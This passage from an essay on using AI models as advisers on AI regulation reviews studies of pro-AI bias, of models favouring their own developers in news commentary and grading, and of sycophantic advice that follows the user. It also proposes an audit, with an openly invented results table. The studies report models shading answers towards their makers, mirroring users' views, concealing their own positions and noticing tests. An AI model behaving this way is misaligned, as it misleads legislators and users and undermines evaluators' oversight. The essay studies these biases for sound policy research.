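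An institution could also drop an option because of bad legal advice. For example, an AI adviser might tell an American legislator that licensing AI models would violate the constitutional right to free speech. A confident answer either way would be premature. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, or on the outputs of language models. Lower courts have allowed restrictions on what software does when the government had a substantial interest, but the paper warns policymakers not to assume that courts will give AI models less protection.

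An AI adviser would also narrow the list of options if it removed unpopular ones. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that citizens strongly support regulating AI, and generally prefer safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation and international to national approaches. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 agreed that the government should regulate AI, and 16 percent disagreed. An adviser that screened options by popularity might therefore drop "no new rules". But these surveys of what people want can't show which option would work best.

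### Models that overrate AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, ran three experiments on the same 11 models to test whether models favour AI as a subject. Four were closed commercial models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. The other seven, which anyone can download, were two of Alibaba's Qwen models and one model each from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and IBM.

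The first experiment used 100 prompts requesting ranked lists of five recommendations, such as the best investment sectors or fields of study. The prompts covered 20 questions, each worded five ways. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists and usually came first, with an average position of 1.23 when it appeared. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, but in only 61 percent of those about careers and 41 percent of those about investment.

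These figures measure how prominent AI is, not whether it is too prominent, since nobody knows how often it ought to appear. The prompts also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and Trabelsi and colleagues cite work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

In the second experiment, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs in US government records. Half had AI-related titles, and the researchers matched these to other jobs by year, occupation, state, industry, full-time status and wage level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0 percent for AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap for individual models ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

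The researchers then swapped only the titles within 495 pairs of jobs. An AI-related title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2 percent, although the recorded salaries of the AI jobs were only 2.7 percent higher.

The weak point is the records, which give the prevailing wage, a standard rate that usually depends on occupation, place and experience, but not on job title. If employers pay more than this rate for AI work, the models' estimates could be closer to real pay than the comparison suggests.

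The third experiment avoided this problem because it used counts of degrees and other credentials that American institutions had awarded. The models estimated 608 annual totals, half for AI programmes and half for similar programmes in other areas of computing. Their overestimates were 28 percent larger for AI, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 46 percent. The difference was 39 percent when AI was compared with computer science alone, but that comparison used only 84 totals.

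A difference of 28 percent can amount to less than one degree awarded. In 209 of the 608 cases the true total was zero, so the researchers added one to every estimate and every true total before dividing. If two new programmes award no degrees and a model predicts 2 for the computing programme, a 28 percent larger overestimate means that it predicts about 2.9 for the AI programme. Still, all 11 models showed a difference in the same direction in both the salary and credential experiments, so a general tendency to overrate AI is likely.

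None of the three experiments tested advice on AI regulation, and the bias could push that advice in either direction. A model that overestimates what AI will achieve may exaggerate the benefits lost by slowing it down. It may also give the dangers more weight and recommend stricter rules.

### Tests involving the models' own developers

Finke and Casper (2026) came closer to measuring the conflict of interest in *Corporate Loyalty*, a study of how models discuss bad news about AI companies. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories and asked questions such as how an article reflected on the company's chief executive. Other models rated how favourable the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to that company than to others, after allowing for how damaging each story was and how favourable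 each model was in general. This estimate can range from −1, the largest possible bias against a model's own company, to 1, the largest possible bias towards it.

| Company | Bias towards own company | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
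| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The bias was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. A reader of one answer would hardly notice the smaller effects, but a model repeats them across millions of conversations. For the four companies with a clear bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. The bias may really be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

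Two of the 25 questions were about regulation. When a story reported OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, a DeepSeek model denied that this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more: "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." That may be a fair response to a rival's unproven allegation, and Finke and Casper chose the example because it was unusually favourable. Their estimates combine all 25 questions, so they don't show whether the bias extends to advice on regulation.

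*Value Leakage* gives a similar result for Anthropic and Google but a different one for OpenAI. When a user mentioned a possible investment and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude, which may make Claude look worse by comparison. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that the estimate was biased.

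The same researchers also had AI agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers attributed to Claude than to those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A regulator that uses AI to compare developers' safety reports should therefore remove the companies' names first, though the text may still reveal who wrote it.

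There is less evidence on decisions about advanced AI. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a study by Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa in which language models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). No one seems to have published a test in which several models were asked whether governments should slow or halt AI development and the options they offered were recorded.

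Stricter rules may also serve a developer's interests. A large developer might benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Amodei called for a slowdown that would affect Anthropic too. An adviser biased towards a developer could therefore add strict options as well as remove them.

### Advice that follows the asker

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested how much six AI models' advice depends on the user's view and how much it depends on the position the model takes when forced to choose between two answers. The researchers used 220 contested questions, including 50 on public policy and others on how much authority AI systems should have over what people believe. They first made each model choose an answer to each question, then opened new conversations in which the user leaned towards one answer or the other.

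Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that supported the answer the model had chosen. Suppose a reply scores 3 when the user already leans towards that answer and −1 when the user leans the other way. The average of the two scores, 1, measures the influence of the model's position, and half the difference between them, 2, measures the influence of the user's.

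On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen and Ministral mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own position more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 percent of replies, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Claude on 4 percent.

Across all subjects, models one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46 percent of replies when it conflicted with their own, and in 16 percent when it agreed with their own. When models criticised the user's position in reply to a hypothetical question, 85 percent of the time they did not disclose that they had a view of their own.

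If these results carry over to AI policy, a legislator who wants a halt and one who wants no new rules could each get a briefing from GPT that supports their position, while Grok might give both much the same advice. This is an inference, because the study doesn't report a separate test of those options.

The study also found that all six models argued either side almost equally well when asked to make the strongest case for it. As a precaution, a committee could therefore ask for the best case for each of the seven options separately, instead of asking which is best. This works only for options that somebody has already named.

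### An audit of AI policy advice

Researchers could directly measure which options models leave out. For example, they could test six models from developers in the United States, China and Europe. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives a reason to include developers from different regions, since a developer subject to China's rules may face different consequences for a partisan answer than one subject to the EU's.

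The audit would ask each model four open questions, such as "What could our government do about the most advanced AI models in the next two years?" None would mention regulation or name an option. Each question would come from five kinds of asker: a legislator from a small country, a safety campaigner, a start-up founder, an employee of an AI developer, and someone who gives no details. With 20 new conversations for each combination of model, question and asker, the audit would collect 2,400 answers (6 × 4 × 5 × 20).

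The requests should look like ordinary work, because Claude models in Finke and Casper's study sometimes mentioned that they might be facing a test. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) is a useful precedent because it presented decisions to models as real ones that organisations had to make.

People who don't know which model or asker produced an answer would then record:

- which of the seven options appear, and in what order
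- any options outside the seven, such as a subpoena
- how many advantages and objections the answer gives for each option
- whether it calls an option unrealistic, and what reason it gives

Human experts would answer the same questions without AI. Choosing these experts is difficult because experts on AI disagree about what the problem is. Thousands of researchers signed public letters in 2023 calling for a pause in AI research, and nearly all critics of those letters objected that the letters neglected the harm AI already does, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). The audit should recruit signatories and critics, along with company staff, civil-liberties lawyers and opponents of new rules, and report each group's lists separately.

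The next table shows invented results for one question. They include lists from 60 experts and 80 answers from each type of asker, pooled across four of the models.

| Option | Experts | AI, no details about the asker | AI, asker works for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | 85% | 99% | 98% |
| Licensed evaluators | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| Power to block a model | 45% | 40% | 21% |
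| Liability | 55% | 50% | 29% |
| Court-ordered halt | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| International agreement | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| No new rules | 25% | 4% | 19% |

In this example, the models rarely mention the two most extreme options, except that they do mention "no new rules" when the asker works for a developer. A bias towards developers would not explain the middle column, because "no new rules" would burden developers least. The models seem to prefer moderate options and then adjust to the asker. The drop in blocking power from 40 to 21 percent is consistent with a true difference of 5 to 33 percentage points.

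Some of the experts proposed a halt, but the models never did. This finding is useful even though the experts' percentages aren't a standard the models should match. The share proposing a halt would have risen if the researchers had invited more of its supporters. The researchers should next ask each model about a halt by name, to learn whether it can discuss the option.

Researchers could also test whether a model favors a particular company. Suppose model A rates the case for blocking its own developer's next model at 2.0 out of 5, and the case for blocking a rival's at 3.0. Other companies' models rate the same two cases at 2.8 and 3.0, perhaps because A's developer has better safeguards than the rival. Model A's gap is 1.0 and the others' is 0.2, so the bias is 0.8 points, not the 1.0 that researchers would have reported without the comparison.

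Researchers would need to repeat the audit when developers release new versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* warns that a developer can change a system without changing its average stance much, so the researchers should also report how much the answers vary. Even a good audit would show only what models propose. To learn whether officials then consider fewer options, researchers would have to randomly assign legislative staff to work with or without an AI adviser.

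### Cheaper policy design

AI advice could also bring more people into this debate. Large developers employ lawyers and policy staff who can write a bill, while a small country may have two officials for all of its technology policy. Suppose those officials have 40 working days before a vote and need ten to write a proper account of each option. They could cover only four of the seven options, but could cover all seven if an AI adviser halved the work.

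Current models know enough to help. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) gave ten models professional exams in privacy and AI governance, and the best matched or exceeded human performance. But the exams test knowledge of existing rules and practice, so a high score doesn't show that a model can devise a good new rule.

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool for people who want to understand or change AI laws. It has a library of 3,653 documents from city, state and national governments. Users can ask questions, open the passage behind an answer, read a bill from the viewpoint of a developer or an ordinary citizen, and redraft it. On 360 test questions, the tool found an average of 83.0 percent of the relevant evidence, compared with 80.5 percent for the best alternative. It therefore missed 17 percent on average, which matters if the missing evidence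 includes an exception that changes what a bill does.

The researchers also watched 24 people use the tool to read two AI bills that were new to them. When asked what they would change, most participants raised practical questions that would be useful to a legislature, such as whom a bill covered, how licences would operate and who would enforce it. However, participants rarely opened the citations to check an answer, and the study didn't test the redrafting feature. The results therefore suggest that AI can help newcomers criticise a bill, but they don't show whether it helps them write a better alternative.

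The library itself could make proposals more alike. Most of its binding AI legislation comes from the United States, while most other countries have only national strategies. A small country that looks there for model wording would find mostly American bills, written for American courts and agencies. Whether countries would copy them can only be inferred.

Easy drafting can also hide weak reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that language models can turn poor evidence about cause and effect into fluent policy proposals, which organisations may adopt without enough checking. AI policy has few precedents, so officials have little evidence to check these proposals against. AI developers can use AI to draft proposals too, and they have stronger, unreleased models. Small groups may therefore propose more without gaining influence relative to these companies.

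### Less time to decide

The pace of AI research affects how long governments have to develop any of these options. The best evidence of that pace comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and took no payment.

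METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main benchmark gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

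Suppose a law takes 18 months to write and pass. Its drafters would need to anticipate 18 months of AI progress at the old pace, the equivalent of about 25 months at 1.4 times that pace, and about 34 months at 1.9 times. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so doubling the pace of progress through methods alone would require them to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better methods, Cotra calculates, labour must speed up by the square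 of that, or four to nine times. Because new ideas get harder to find, Cotra's rough guess for the present speed-up is ten times. This estimate is inferred from a simple model, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Legislators have seen only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate a ratio of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible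 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A legislator who asked an AI adviser in September about the pace of research could have received an accurate summary of the public statement and still underestimated the urgency.

Shorter deadlines probably favour options that somebody has already drafted. Suppose a legislature has eight weeks to respond to a dangerous new model. Adapting an existing transparency bill takes three weeks, while designing a power to block models takes twenty. An AI adviser can list both options in seconds, but only the transparency bill will be ready for the vote. Organisations that can afford to keep bills ready, including the developers, would have more influence over which options legislatures seriously consider.

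AI could weaken this effect if drafting takes most of the time. If it cut the work on the blocking power from twenty weeks to six, both options would be ready. It would help much less if most of the twenty weeks went to hearings, negotiations between parties or hiring people who can judge whether a model is dangerous. No study has measured either effect on AI legislation.

A legislature can draft measures before it needs them, including ones most members currently oppose. Members could list the options themselves before consulting an AI adviser, as in the committee procedure, and then have it develop each one. A draft halt order that sets out who could lift it, and on what evidence, would give them something specific to compare with a transparency bill when they have only eight weeks.
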